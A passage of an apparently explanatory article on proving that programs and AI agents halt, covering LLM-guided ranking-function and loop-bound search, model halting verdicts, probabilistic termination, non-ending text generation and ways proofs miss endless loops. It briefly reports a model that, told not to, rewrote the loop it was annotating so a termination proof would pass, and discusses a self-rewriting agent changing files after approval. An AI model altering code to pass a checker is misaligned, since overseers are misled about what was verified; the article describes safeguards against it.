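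Medley and Manolios published a system that returns counterexamples to a language model and asks for a new ranking function. Later the same year, Li and colleagues described RAINFALL as, to their knowledge, the first system to generate, verify and refine ranking functions with a language model. RAINFALL's contribution is better seen as applying this loop to C programs, with several forms of ranking function and a strong existing verifier.

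Its test programs also cover a narrow range, since each contains a single while-loop and is known to halt. Programs with several loops can in principle be reduced to single loops, but the experiments didn't test this, and Medley and Manolios's results suggest that a conventional tool should do this reduction. The programs are public, so the model may have seen them in training, although Li and colleagues know of no public version that contains the assertions RAINFALL requires.

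### Asking for a bound instead

A model may estimate how long a loop can run more easily than it can describe the loop's progress at every step. In *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification*, Gong, Huang and He (2026) use LIFT, a system that prompts a model for an upper limit on the number of rounds. A formal checker tests the limit, and if the limit is too low or too hard to check, the model receives feedback and generates another.

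A valid limit on the number of rounds gives a rank, which is the number of rounds left before the limit. The limit doesn't have to be tight, so the model can overestimate. But no limit computed from the starting values works for a program that sets q to an arbitrary value and then counts it down.

Gong and colleagues report that LIFT proved 152 of 171 public programs, more than the other tools they tested. When Li and colleagues ran LIFT with their own model and budget on 170 programs from the same collection, it proved 140 and RAINFALL proved 161. Li and colleagues argue that ranking functions are also more informative than loop bounds because they are exact, whereas loop bounds give only an upper limit. Ranking functions aren't always exact, though, since the quadratic rank for the loop with x and y also gives only an upper limit.

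### When the checker is the weak point

A better model can't help if the checker can't confirm a correct answer. Li and colleagues examined nine programs on which RAINFALL failed. Five had loops that used remainders or products of variables, and the checker, UAutomizer, reached its one-minute limit without a verdict on the proposed rank. With ten minutes, it verified three of the five. Giacobbe and colleagues likewise found that as they added conditions to a loop, checking the network became the bottleneck before training did.

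The choice of ranking function can therefore depend on what the checker handles well. For three other programs, DeepSeek proposed ranking functions with separate cases over large ranges of numbers. UAutomizer couldn't verify them in ten minutes, but it verified those from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within one minute.

Some researchers don't ask a model to choose the rank. *AutoACSL* (2026) argues that a model often can't infer one accurately from code alone, because this requires following values through every recursive call. Its system uses conventional program analysis to find arguments that consistently decrease, then has the model write the formal statement. *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (2026) describes a system that writes recursive programs with a model's help but computes the rank beforehand from the input types. This works for programs that follow a common pattern, such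 as processing the rest of a list in each call, but not for loops that need an unusual rank.

A model can also help with the proof after someone else has chosen the rank. *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points* (2026) is about a method that multiplies large numbers by splitting them into smaller ones. The paper measures progress by the size of the remaining problem, and an AI prover called Aristotle helped prove in Lean that this size decreases until it reaches a fixed threshold.

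### Verdicts without proofs

The case for trusting models' verdicts is that models can be right about programs for which nobody has a proof. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave five models 2,328 C programs from the 2025 verification competition and asked whether each halts on every input. They took ten answers per program and counted a verdict only if none of the ten contradicted it. Under the competition's scoring rules, GPT-5 scored 3,520 out of a possible 4,079 points. The best conventional tool, an earlier version of PROTON, had scored 3,685, and UAutomizer 3,334. The comparison is approximate because the models hadn't entered the competition or worked under its limits on computing resources.

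The rules give 2 points for correctly answering that a program halts, without requiring a proof, and deduct 32 if that answer is wrong. Answering "halts" therefore gains points on average whenever the answer is more than about 94 percent likely to be right. That accuracy may be enough to win a competition, but the chance that 20 independent verdicts would all be right at 94 percent each is less than one in three. Taking several answers from the same model reduces random errors but not mistakes the model makes every time.

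For a program that can run forever, a model earns a point for a correct verdict only if it also supplies a valid *witness*, a graph of the program that contains an endless loop. UAutomizer accepted the witness for only 41.4 percent of GPT-5's correct verdicts on these programs. None of the rejections were due to formatting errors.

The Code World Model, an open model from Meta, correctly answered that one of the test programs can run forever, but it gave the wrong witness. While i is negative, the program adds 1 to i unless i is −5, so it gets stuck at −5 if i starts there or lower. The model's witness graph repeated the step that adds 1 to i, but i can't keep rising forever while staying negative. The endless loop skips this step.

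The low rate of valid witnesses doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5 guessed its other verdicts. The witness format is complicated, and Sultan and colleagues used only one validator, while the competition accepts a witness if any of several validators does. For 40 short programs, they also asked three other models for simpler evidence, a formula for the inputs that make the program run forever, such as i ≤ −5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a correct formula in 87 percent of attempts and a valid graph in 80 percent. But these programs are much easier than most of the competition's.

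GPT-5 made more mistakes on longer programs. The programs it correctly identified as halting averaged about 4,400 tokens, while those it wrongly said would halt averaged about 13,500. Medley and Manolios warn that the competition's programs are public, so models may have memorized some answers. Sultan and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain their results, since weaker models did badly and performance fell on harder programs. This is reasonable evidence, but memorization may still have helped with some programs.

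Newer models have replaced GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and there is less evidence about how reliable their verdicts are. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) reports one revealing case from a test of 14 models. A loop runs while i and j are both positive:

- if i is less than j, it swaps them;
- if i is greater than j, it sets j to i;
- if they are equal, it lowers i by 1.

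From i = 3 and j = 3, the values become (2, 3), then (3, 2), then (3, 3) again, so the loop never ends. Seven models got this wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 argued that i keeps falling and so must reach 0. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 got it right, but so did the older DeepSeek R1, and one program is weak evidence of progress in general. If Sonnet had proposed i as a ranking function, a checker would have rejected it, because the swap raises i from 2 to 3.

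Newer models have also done well at supplying ranks. On the 170 programs that Li and colleagues used to compare models, RAINFALL proved 163 with GPT-5.5, 161 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 160 with Claude Opus 4.7. With Qwen-Plus 3.6 it proved only 138, fewer than several older tools, though a weak model can't cause an invalid proof to be accepted.

Sultan and colleagues recommend pairing models with proof checkers in practical systems. A verdict without a proof is still useful when mistakes do little harm, such as when a programmer is choosing which loops to inspect first.

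### From test programs to agents

These experiments tested ordinary C and Java programs and functions written for ACL2s, not agent procedures. None of the programs called a learned model or rewrote its own code.

The methods could in principle apply to an agent's outer loop if the output of the agent's model is treated as arbitrary, like the input that many of the C programs read. For the agent with at most five attempts per task, the rank-guessing model would then have to produce the pair (tasks left, attempts left), which is simpler than many of the ranks RAINFALL found. But a loop that ends only when the agent's model outputs "done" has no rank if that output is arbitrary.

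Real agent code may also be harder to analyze than the code in these tests. Hou and colleagues found feedback loops that depended on links inside toolkits and did not appear in a project's own code. A system designed for a single while-loop would miss these unless someone first translated the whole procedure into a form it could handle.

RAINFALL is itself a simple agent procedure, because it repeatedly calls a model and acts on the output. The model may never find a valid rank, so Li and colleagues stopped each search after six model queries or 30 minutes. A gate for rewrites could set similar limits and reject any new version whose proof isn't ready in time. For the rank ω·r + s, a model could also propose the new version's step limit s, much as LIFT's model proposes loop bounds. The agent would adopt the rewrite only if a checker confirmed the limit.

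## Whether halting with probability one is enough

A loop that ends only when the agent's model outputs "done" has no rank, but a language model usually picks its output at random, and the probabilities can support a proof of the weaker claim that the loop halts with probability one. Suppose the model outputs "done" with probability 1/10 in every round, whatever happened earlier. The chance that the loop is still running after t rounds is then 0.9ᵗ, which approaches zero as t grows. An endless run is still possible, but it has probability zero.

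Computer scientists call halting with probability one *almost-sure termination*. *Lexicographic Ranking Supermartingales* (2017) distinguishes it from *positive termination*, which means that the expected number of steps is finite. Both definitions require the guarantee to hold whatever the nonrandom choices are, such as what a user types or what a document contains.

### A rank that falls on average

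A *ranking supermartingale* is like a ranking function, except that it has to fall only on average instead of at every step. It gives every state a number that is at least 0. A single step may raise this number, but as long as the procedure is running, the expected number after the next step must be lower than the current one by at least a fixed amount ε.

This gives a limit on the expected number of steps. Let Y₀ be the starting rank and T the number of steps until the procedure halts. Step n + 1 happens only if T is greater than n, so it lowers the expected rank by at least ε·P(T > n). All these falls together can't exceed Y₀, because the rank never drops below 0. The sum of P(T > n) over n = 0, 1, 2, … is the expected value of T. Therefore

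expected steps ≤ Y₀/ε.

The procedure halts with probability one because its expected number of steps is finite, and it would be infinite if endless runs had a positive probability. *Supermartingales, Ranking Functions and Probabilistic Lambda Calculus* (2021) states both results. For the loop that waits for "done", the rank can be 1 while the loop runs and 0 afterwards. The rank falls by 1/10 per round on average, so the loop takes at most ten rounds on average.

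### Three random walks

Suppose an agent has n open tasks. Each step either closes one task or adds one, and the agent stops when none are left. The number of open tasks is then a random walk on the whole numbers that stops at 0.

If a step closes a task with probability 3/4, the number falls by 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 on average. The bound gives at most 2n expected steps, and the expected number is exactly 2n because the average fall is always 1/2 and the walk ends exactly at 0.

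With even odds, the average number of tasks doesn't change. If the walk also stops at some ceiling N, its average final position is still n, so it reaches N first with probability n/N and 0 first with probability 1 − n/N. The second probability approaches 1 as N grows, so without a ceiling the walk halts with probability one.

Its expected number of steps is nevertheless infinite. From position x, the expected square of the next position is [(x + 1)² + (x − 1)²]/2 = x² + 1, so the expected square rises by 1 with every step. It starts at n². With the ceiling, the walk ends at N with probability n/N and otherwise at 0, so the expected square ends at N²·(n/N) = nN. The expected number of steps is the difference, n(N − n), which grows without limit as N rises. When the procedure starts with a single task, about 8 percent of runs are still going after 100 steps, and about 0.8 percent after 10,000.

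If each step adds a task with probability 3/4 and otherwise removes one, the chance q of ever getting from one task to none satisfies q = 1/4 + (3/4)q², because after a step up to two tasks the walk has to come down by one twice. The solutions are 1/3 and 1. If x is the number of tasks left, the average of 3⁻ˣ stays the same from step to step. Since 3⁻ˣ starts at 1/3 and equals 1 when no tasks are left, the chance of reaching that point can't exceed 1/3, so q = 1/3.

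| Chance of closing a task | Average change per step | Chance of halting from 1 task | Expected steps from 1 task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | −1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | infinite |
| 1/4 | +1/2 | 1/3 | infinite |

The walk with even odds has no ranking supermartingale, since one would make the expected number of steps finite. *New Approaches for Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs* (2018) therefore develops other methods for such programs. *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (2017) gives a rule that covers this walk as well as every program with a ranking supermartingale. The rule lets the rank stay the same on average, provided it always has some chance of falling. The chance and size of the fall may shrink only as the rank grows. The number of open tasks can serve as the rank for this walk, because it always falls by 1 with probability 1/2.

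One can prove that the walk that drifts upwards halts with probability less than one. *A new rule for almost-certain termination of probabilistic- and demonic programs* (2016) describes *repulsing supermartingales*, which can be used for such proofs.

### What probability zero leaves out

The argument for accepting almost-sure termination is that nobody will ever see an event of probability zero. An agent that closes tasks with probability 3/4 is far more likely to stop because of a power failure than to run forever.

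This argument is convincing for a procedure with a small expected number of steps, but less so for the walk with even odds. The walk's endless runs also have probability zero, yet the average number of steps per run keeps growing as more runs finish, because a few are enormously long. Someone who pays for an agent's computing time therefore needs positive termination, which also lets them choose a sensible round cap. If the expected number of steps is 20, at most 1 percent of runs last 2,000 steps or more, so a cap of 2,000 guarantees halting and rarely interrupts useful work.

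Halting with probability one is not enough for a proof assistant, which has to rule out every definition that doesn't terminate. The guarantee also depends on the assumed probabilities. If a proof assumes that the agent closes a task with probability 3/4 and the true probability is 1/4, the proof may be valid, but it doesn't apply to that agent.

### Text that never ends

A language model generates text one token at a time until it picks a special end token. If the chance of picking it shrinks as the text gets longer, the text may never end. The table compares three cases. Each chance is the probability that token t is the end token, given that the text hasn't already ended.

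| Chance that token t ends the text | Still going after t tokens | After 1,000 tokens | Never ends | Expected length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.9ᵗ | almost 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 1/(t + 1) | 0.1% | 0 | infinite |
| 1/(t + 1)² | (t + 2)/(2t + 2) | 50.05% | 1/2 | infinite |

In the second case, the chance of still going after t steps is (1/2)·(2/3)·…·(t/(t + 1)) = 1/(t + 1), which approaches 0, so the text ends with probability one. Its expected length is still infinite, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … diverges. In the third case, the factors are 1 − 1/(t + 1)² = t(t + 2)/(t + 1)², and their product approaches 1/2, so half of all texts never end even though the end token has a positive probability at every step.

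In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) call a model *tight* if its output ends with probability one. They prove that a model is tight if and only if its end-token probabilities at each length sum to infinity or one of them is 1. Each probability is an average over all texts that have reached that length. A model that can end only at every second token, with probability 1/10 each time, is therefore tight.

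### Models that halt and decoders that don't

Du and colleagues also prove that every *Transformer*, the network design behind most language models, is tight if it has a fixed number of layers. The vocabulary is finite, so the vectors that enter the network lie within fixed bounds. Each layer is continuous and mixes earlier vectors by averaging, so its outputs also stay within fixed bounds, however long the text gets. The end token's score therefore can't fall arbitrarily far below the others, and the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities gives it at least a fixed positive probability ξ at every step. This makes the expected length at most 1/ξ.

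This bound can be too large to be useful. If the end token's score is always 30 below that of a single alternative, ξ is about 10⁻¹³ and the expected length is about ten trillion tokens. The proof also requires bounded positional encodings, the vectors or rotations that represent each token's position. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that two standard kinds, sinusoidal and rotary, are bounded, but not every kind is.

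More importantly, the theorem assumes that a program samples from the model's full probability distribution, but in practice programs often discard unlikely tokens first. Greedy decoding keeps only the most likely token, top-k sampling keeps the k most likely, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) constructs a model that always ranks the end token last. Its output ends with probability one under full sampling, but never ends under any method that always discards the last-ranked token.

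They looked for the same problem in trained models. Small recurrent networks, an older design, were given sentences from Wikipedia to continue. With full sampling, every continuation ended within 1,500 tokens. With greedy decoding, 12.35 percent of continuations from one type of network and 1.53 percent from another had not ended by then. For the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early Transformer, 37.91 percent of greedy continuations had not ended after 500 tokens.

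Welleck and colleagues also tested a nucleus method that always keeps the end token, which ensures halting with probability one for these networks. Up to 0.04 percent of its outputs still exceeded the 1,500-token cutoff, though a cutoff can't show that a text would have gone on forever. Their other remedy changes the model so that the end token's probability rises at every step and eventually exceeds that of every other token. This removed the unfinished outputs from GPT-2, but its *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 20.92 to 27.25.

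Some later tools assume tightness. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a verifier that bounds the probability that a model's response satisfies a rule. One of its lemmas assumes that generation ends with probability one or has a maximum length, because otherwise the probabilities of all complete responses could sum to less than 1.

### Loops in reasoning models

Newer models can get stuck as well. For *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave problems from a mathematics contest to open models that write out long chains of reasoning. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model that had generated its training examples, looped in 4 percent.

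One of their explanations starts with a step that is hard to learn. Suppose the training examples take the right next step 70 percent of the time and go back to an earlier point 30 percent of the time. If a model can't distinguish the right step from four other possible steps, it splits the 70 percent evenly among the five, 14 percent each. Going back is then the most likely action, so greedy decoding chooses it every time and never gets past this step, whereas random sampling eventually does.

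Pipis and colleagues found that more randomness made loops rarer, but the small models' responses remained longer than their teachers'. They also describe how a model becomes more confident in repeating a text the more often it has repeated it, so its chance of escape shrinks over time, as in the table of end-token probabilities. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports severe repetition in most of the reasoning models it tested, including closed commercial ones.

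A procedure can also keep running even when every call to its model returns. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) studies a procedure that asks a model for facts about a topic, then keeps asking about each new name in the answers. In tests that varied the language of the questions, only seven of ten runs ended. The others kept producing slightly different synonyms for things already on the list. Of five models that ran on local computers, three hadn't finished after 96 hours. If each answer adds more than one new name on average, the number of open questions drifts upwards, like the third random walk.

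### Learned certificates

A *certificate* is a function that proves a property of a system, such as a ranking supermartingale for halting. Finding one is harder for a robot controlled by a neural network than for a counter. Suppose a robot starts 8 meters from its charger and stops once it is within 1 meter. Each step halves the distance with probability 3/4. With probability 1/4, the wheels slip and the distance doubles. The distance shrinks by an average of one eighth per step, which is at least 1/8 meter while the robot is still moving. With distance as the rank, the expected number of steps is at most 8/(1/8) = 64. The base-2 logarithm of the distance gives a tighter bound. It starts at 3 and falls by an average of 1/2 per step, so the expected number of steps is at most 6.

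For a complicated system, researchers train a second network as the certificate. The method resembles the one Giacobbe and colleagues used for ordinary programs, but the training penalizes the network whenever its *expected* next value isn't low enough. A checker can then cover the infinitely many states by testing a fine grid of them with a safety margin. Suppose the certificate's value falls by at least 0.1 on average at every grid point, every state is within 0.01 of a grid point, and the average fall changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. Then the average fall is at least 0.08 everywhere. If the check fails somewhere, training resumes with the failing states. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić published a learner-verifier framework for such systems in 2023.

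Certificates can also prove an upper limit on the chance of an accident. If a function is never negative, doesn't rise on average, starts at 1 and is at least 100 in every dangerous state, the chance of ever reaching such a state is at most 1 percent. The theory behind a certificate needs checking too. In 2023, Oswin So, Andrew Clark and Chuchu Fan reported that the almost-sure safety guarantees claimed for one related type of certificate don't hold.

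Recent work extends certificates beyond halting. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) concerns a broad class of claims about endless runs, such as the claim that a server answers every request. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) deals with systems whose probabilities contain unknown parameters, and *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) with checking certificates during a run. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) connects certificates with the estimates of future reward that many learning systems already compute.

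A grid works for a robot described by a few numbers, but not for an agent whose state is a long conversation. Nobody has a usable formula for how such an agent's chance of success changes from one round to the next.

### The 4/δ bound

*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by assuming a constant chance of success. It models a pipeline in which a language model and a verifier produce proven code in four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants and completing the proof with a solver. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and the pipeline repeats the stage until it succeeds.

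The number of stages left is a ranking supermartingale that starts at 4 and falls by an average of δ per attempt. The pipeline therefore finishes with probability one and takes 4/δ attempts on average, or 8 if δ is 1/2. This result is correct for the model, but the paper contains two mistakes. One equation gives the average as 4/δ − 3, which would mean one attempt for four stages if δ were 1. The paper also claims that the chance of needing more than k attempts is at most α(1 − δ)ᵏ, with a formula for the constant α. For δ = 1/2 and k = 20, this bound is less than one in 100,000. The true chance, which is that of at most three successes in 20 attempts, is about one in 780.

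Dantas and colleagues tested the bound with 90,000 trials, 10,000 for each of nine values of δ. Every trial finished, and the averages closely matched 4/δ. In each trial, a program drew random numbers from the distribution that the theorem assumes and added them up, without using a language model or a verifier. All the trials together took about a tenth of a second. The results confirm the arithmetic but provide no evidence about real pipelines. The team leaves tests with real models to future work.

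They support their choice of δ with success rates between 0.36 and 0.88 from other papers. One of these, 0.479, is the share of theorems that the AI system Baldur proved in a single attempt. The chance of proving a particular theorem could still be close to 1 for some theorems and 0 for the rest. Suppose the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks. The average is 1/2, so the model predicts two attempts per stage. But the chance that the first k attempts all fail is 1/(k + 1), the same as the chance that the text whose end token has probability 1/(t + 1) continues past k tokens. The stage therefore succeeds with probability one, but the expected number of attempts is infinite.

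In Li and colleagues' results with C programs, success rates fell once the easy tasks were gone. The model's first answer was enough to prove 84 percent of the programs, but the first revision proved only 34 percent of the rest, and all later revisions together proved about a third of what was left. If every attempt had an 84 percent chance of success, six attempts would almost certainly have proved every program, but 25 remained unproved.

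Real pipelines can also move backwards, for example when a failed proof reveals a mistake in the code. Suppose each attempt advances the pipeline one stage with probability 1/4 and otherwise sends it back one stage, or leaves it where it is if it is at the first stage. The pipeline still finishes with probability one, but takes 232 attempts on average instead of the 16 given by 4/δ.

Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that δ may drift. They suggest tracking the recent success rate and clearing the model's context if the rate drops below 0.3. This may help a model that is stuck repeating itself, but not one whose task is beyond its ability. If the code is wrong and the pipeline can't return to an earlier stage to fix it, no proof exists and δ is 0.

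If a correct answer exists, it is plausible that each attempt has at least some fixed chance δ of producing it, because a model that samples from its full distribution can produce any finite text. If the model starts afresh on each attempt, it will eventually produce the answer with probability one. But if the answer has 100 tokens and we know only that each has a probability of at least 1/1,000, the guaranteed value of δ is just 10⁻³⁰⁰.

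## Endless behaviour that a termination proof can miss

A termination proof is about a model of a procedure. The procedure itself may still run forever if the model leaves something out, or if whoever accepted the proof was wrong to do so. A finite proof guarantees that a procedure finishes if all of these conditions hold:

1. The rank's order is well-founded, and the rank really falls in the arithmetic that the computer uses.
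2. Every step finishes.
3. The proof covers every possible step, including those taken by users and other programs.
4. The program that runs is the program in the proof.
5. The checker accepts only valid proofs.
6. The theory behind the proof is right whenever it proves that something halts.

### Numbers on a real machine

The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, … never reaches zero in the real numbers. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, it reaches zero after 1,075 halvings because the computer rounds the last result down. Li and colleagues note that every finite set of numbers is well-founded under the usual order. A rank stored in a fixed number of bits therefore can't keep decreasing forever.

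Rounding can keep a loop's rank from falling. Suppose a loop subtracts 1 from x as long as x is positive. For real numbers, x rounded up is a rank, because it falls by 1 each round. Near 10¹⁷, however, neighboring 64-bit floating-point numbers are 16 apart, so the computer rounds 10¹⁷ − 1 back to 10¹⁷. If x starts at 10¹⁷, it never changes and the loop runs forever. Rounding can also cause endless runs with small numbers. A loop that starts with x at 1 and subtracts 0.1 until x equals 0 should take ten rounds. But the computer can't store 0.1 exactly, so after ten rounds x is about 1.4·10⁻¹⁶. The next round makes x negative, so x never equals 0 and the loop never stops.

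Machine integers don't round, but in many languages they wrap round from the largest value to the smallest. Suppose a loop adds 1 to i as long as i is at most n. Its rank is n − i + 1. With 8-bit integers, which range from −128 to 127, and n = 127, the loop behaves like this:

| Round | i | n − i + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 127 | 126 | 2 |
| 128 | 127 | 1 |
| 129 | −128 | 256 |
| 130 | −127 | 255 |

The loop never ends because every signed 8-bit integer is at most 127. A cap on rounds can fail in the same way. If an unsigned 8-bit counter wraps from 255 to 0, it never reaches a cap of 300.

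Li and colleagues ignore overflow when they prove that the loop with x and y halts. They follow earlier work and say that a separate safety check usually deals with it. The survey by Ben-Amram and colleagues also assumes ideal integers, rationals or reals. This is reasonable if someone does the separate check, which has to show that no variable leaves its range. The loop with x and y would fail that check with 32-bit integers, because the first subtraction overflows when x = 2,147,483,647 and y = −1. A programmer can avoid the problem by using a language such as Python, whose integers can grow until memory runs out.

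### Steps that never finish

A *hidden infinite step* is an operation that counts as one finite step in a proof but may never finish. For example, the agent with a fixed list of tasks and at most five attempts at each has the pair (tasks left, attempts left) as its rank. If the rank is (3, 2) when the agent requests a page from a server that accepts the connection but never replies, it stays at (3, 2) forever. A monitor that compares the rank before and after each step finds no error, because the step never ends. A cap on rounds doesn't help either, because the next round never begins.

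An inner loop can cause the same problem. RAINFALL, the system of Li and colleagues, treats each round of a loop as a single step and doesn't model the states in between. It handles only programs with one while-loop, where this is usually harmless. But suppose an outer loop counts i down from 10, and in each round an inner loop waits for a signal that never comes. A proof that treats each outer round as one step shows only that i falls whenever a round ends, so it misses the endless wait.

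A procedure can also run forever because it searches for something that doesn't exist. Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose a procedure starts from any number and searches for the next larger pair of twin primes ten times. The number of searches left is a natural number that falls with each success, but that proves halting only if every search ends. If there is a largest pair, a search that starts above it never ends. A proof that the procedure halts from every starting number would therefore have to show that there are infinitely many twin primes, which is a famous open problem.

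A termination proof can also miss agents that wait forever. Suppose two agents may each send three more messages, so the rank is 6, but each is waiting for the other to write first. Programmers call this a *deadlock*. If the model doesn't count waiting as a step, this state has no next state, so the run is finite and the procedure halts by definition. The proof is correct about the model, although neither agent ever finishes its task. An agent can also get stuck waiting for an endless tree of other agents, and its own rank doesn't reveal that problem either.

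One can repair such a proof by breaking the large step into smaller ones and giving them a rank of their own. For nested loops, the pair (rounds left in the outer loop, rounds left in the inner loop) then falls in lexicographic order. This isn't possible for a call to a remote server whose code one can't see, so the call needs a time limit. The timer has to run outside the waiting program, which can't check a clock while it is blocked. When the time runs out, the agent counts the attempt as failed, and its rank falls as usual.

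### A model that filled its context window

A call to a language model can also be a hidden infinite step, because the model may never produce the token that ends its text. Medley and Manolios observed something similar when gpt-oss-120b searched for ranking functions. On hard problems, it sometimes repeated nearly the same reasoning until it filled its *context window*, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. They call this *context-window exhaustion*.

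In the excerpt they print, the model considers the rank

y + 1 + |y| + (3,121 if y ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise).

The model retains y = 1 as a counterexample to this formula, so it tries the formula again with 3,122, then 3,123, then 3,124. None of these changes can help, because the formula adds the large number only if y is 0 or less. Since the number rises every time, no two proposals are identical, and a monitor that checked only for identical proposals would miss the loop.

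The model stopped only when its context window was full, and the researchers counted the attempt as failed because they saw no obvious way to continue. Each problem also had a thirty-minute limit, but in their published algorithm the program checks the clock only between calls to the model, so it would never have reached the check if a call had never returned. Within a call, the rank is the space left in the window, which shrinks with every token.

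### Infinitely many steps in finite time

Some models of physical systems and timed programs allow infinitely many steps in a finite time. Suppose the first step takes 1 second, the second 1/2, the third 1/4, and so on. All the steps together take 2 seconds. Researchers call this *Zeno behavior*, after the Greek philosopher who argued that a runner must complete infinitely many ever shorter stages. It is the reverse of a hidden infinite step:

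| Run | Number of steps | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary endless loop | Infinite | Infinite |
| Hidden infinite step | Finite | Infinite |
| Zeno behavior | Infinite | Finite |

A real computer can't take infinitely many steps in a finite time because each step takes at least some minimum time, but a proof that leaves out this minimum can go wrong. Suppose a procedure has a 3-second deadline, and someone argues that it halts because the time left falls at every step. If the steps take 1, 1/2, 1/4, … seconds, the time left always stays above 1 second, so the model contains an endless run. Requiring every step to take at least a nanosecond fixes the argument, because the procedure can then take at most 3 billion steps before the deadline.

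### Steps taken by something else

Suppose an agent answers emails until its inbox is empty. The number of unread emails is a rank as long as no new ones arrive. If every answer brings a reply, the inbox never empties. The proof has to include the arrival of an email as a possible step, and then the number of unread emails is no longer a rank.

Programmers can also overlook steps in their own code. Suppose an agent starts with five attempts and subtracts one in the last line of a loop. If a tool raises an error, the program jumps back to the top and skips that line. If the tool fails every time, the count stays at five and the agent keeps running.

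In C, the instruction `continue` skips the rest of a round in the same way. RAINFALL replaces it with a jump to a label at the end of the loop. According to the paper, the assertions that test the rank come before this label. If so, any round that ended with `continue` would skip the test, and RAINFALL could approve a loop in which every round ended that way, even if the loop never halted. The paper probably misdescribes the order, because replacing `continue` would serve no purpose if the jump also skipped the test. If RAINFALL did have this error, the experiments couldn't have exposed it, because all the test programs halt.

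Restarts can also undo progress toward halting. If an agent is limited to 20 rounds but always runs out of memory in round 12, a program that restarts it with a fresh counter will keep it running forever. The program has to either keep the counter across restarts or limit the number of restarts, as with rewrites.

Finally, two programs that each halt when run alone may run forever together, like the drafting and editing agents that keep undoing each other's progress. A proof for one program covers the two running together only if it treats the other program's changes as steps.

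### Fairness

Suppose one process repeatedly checks a flag and stops when it is 1. A second process sets the flag to 1. A *scheduler* decides which process runs next. If it always picks the first, the flag stays at 0 and the program never ends. The program therefore has no rank, although most schedulers would eventually run the second process.

A *fairness assumption* excludes such runs. There are two common versions:

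- *Weak fairness* means that a process gets a turn if it stays ready to run without interruption.
- *Strong fairness* means that a process gets turns again and again if it is ready again and again, even with interruptions.

Weak and strong fairness differ if a second process needs a lock that the first keeps taking and releasing. The second process is ready only while the lock is free. Under weak fairness, the scheduler may still pick the first process every time, because the second never stays ready. Under strong fairness, the second eventually gets the lock.

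An ordinary rank can express fairness. At the start, the scheduler chooses any natural number q, the number of times it may still pass over the second process. Each pass lowers q by 1, and when q is 0 the scheduler must run the second process. The rank is ω before the choice and q + 2 afterwards. It drops to 1 when the second process sets the flag, and to 0 when the first process sees the flag and stops.

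Fairness only requires that each agent eventually gets a turn, so no finite log can show that a scheduler is unfair. A developer who needs a testable requirement can require that each agent gets a turn at least once in every 100 steps, which is a safety property. Fairness matters in systems that rank agents by priority, because a low-priority agent may never run if urgent work keeps arriving.

### Proving the wrong program

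Suppose a loop replaces x with x − y while x is positive, and never changes y. If y is 0, the loop runs forever. Someone asks a language model to add a rank to the code, and the model also changes x − y to x − 1. Now x is a valid rank, and the checker accepts the proof. The proof is correct for the edited loop, but the original loop still runs forever when y is 0.

Li and colleagues report this kind of change in the loop with x and y, although they had told the model not to change the code. RAINFALL therefore removes the model's additions and compares the syntax tree of the remaining code, which represents its structure, with that of the original. This comparison caught three errors in tests on 170 programs.

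The additions can also change what a program does. Suppose a loop runs while x is positive and never changes x. A model could compute the new rank with the C expression `--x`, which lowers x by 1 and returns the result. The original code is unchanged, but the loop halts only because of the addition. RAINFALL rejects expressions like this, though none appeared in the experiments.

A compiler can cause a mismatch too. Suppose a C loop adds 1 to a signed integer i as long as i + 1 is greater than i. If i + 1 wraps round to a negative number when i is the largest integer, the loop stops there. But C leaves signed overflow undefined, so a compiler may treat the condition as always true and produce an endless loop.

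An agent that rewrites itself may change a file after the checker approves it but before it runs. A gate can prevent this by storing the approved copy where the agent can't edit it and running only that copy. The same applies to any tools and libraries whose behavior the proof relies on.

### Bugs in termination checkers

Rocq's termination checker is called the *guard checker*. It consists of about 1,000 lines of code, according to *Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq* (Tan and Forster, 2025). Several people have changed it since 1994, loosening it in 2012 and 2024 and tightening it in 2014 and 2022. As a result, it has no exact specification, and without one nobody can formally prove that it is correct. As a first step towards a proof, Tan and Forster have rewritten the guard checker in Rocq itself.

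OSV's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, describes one of its bugs. Rocq accepts a recursive call on a part of the original argument, as when f(1) calls f(0). The call may also go through helper functions. In that case, the guard checker has to know whether a value that starts out smaller is still smaller when it reaches the call. It looked for changes only where a helper called itself, and overlooked calls from one helper to another. In simplified form, the following definition could pass:

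1. f(1) calls the helper g with 0, which is a part of 1.
2. g adds 1 and passes the result to the helper h.
3. h calls f(1) and adds 1 to whatever it returns.

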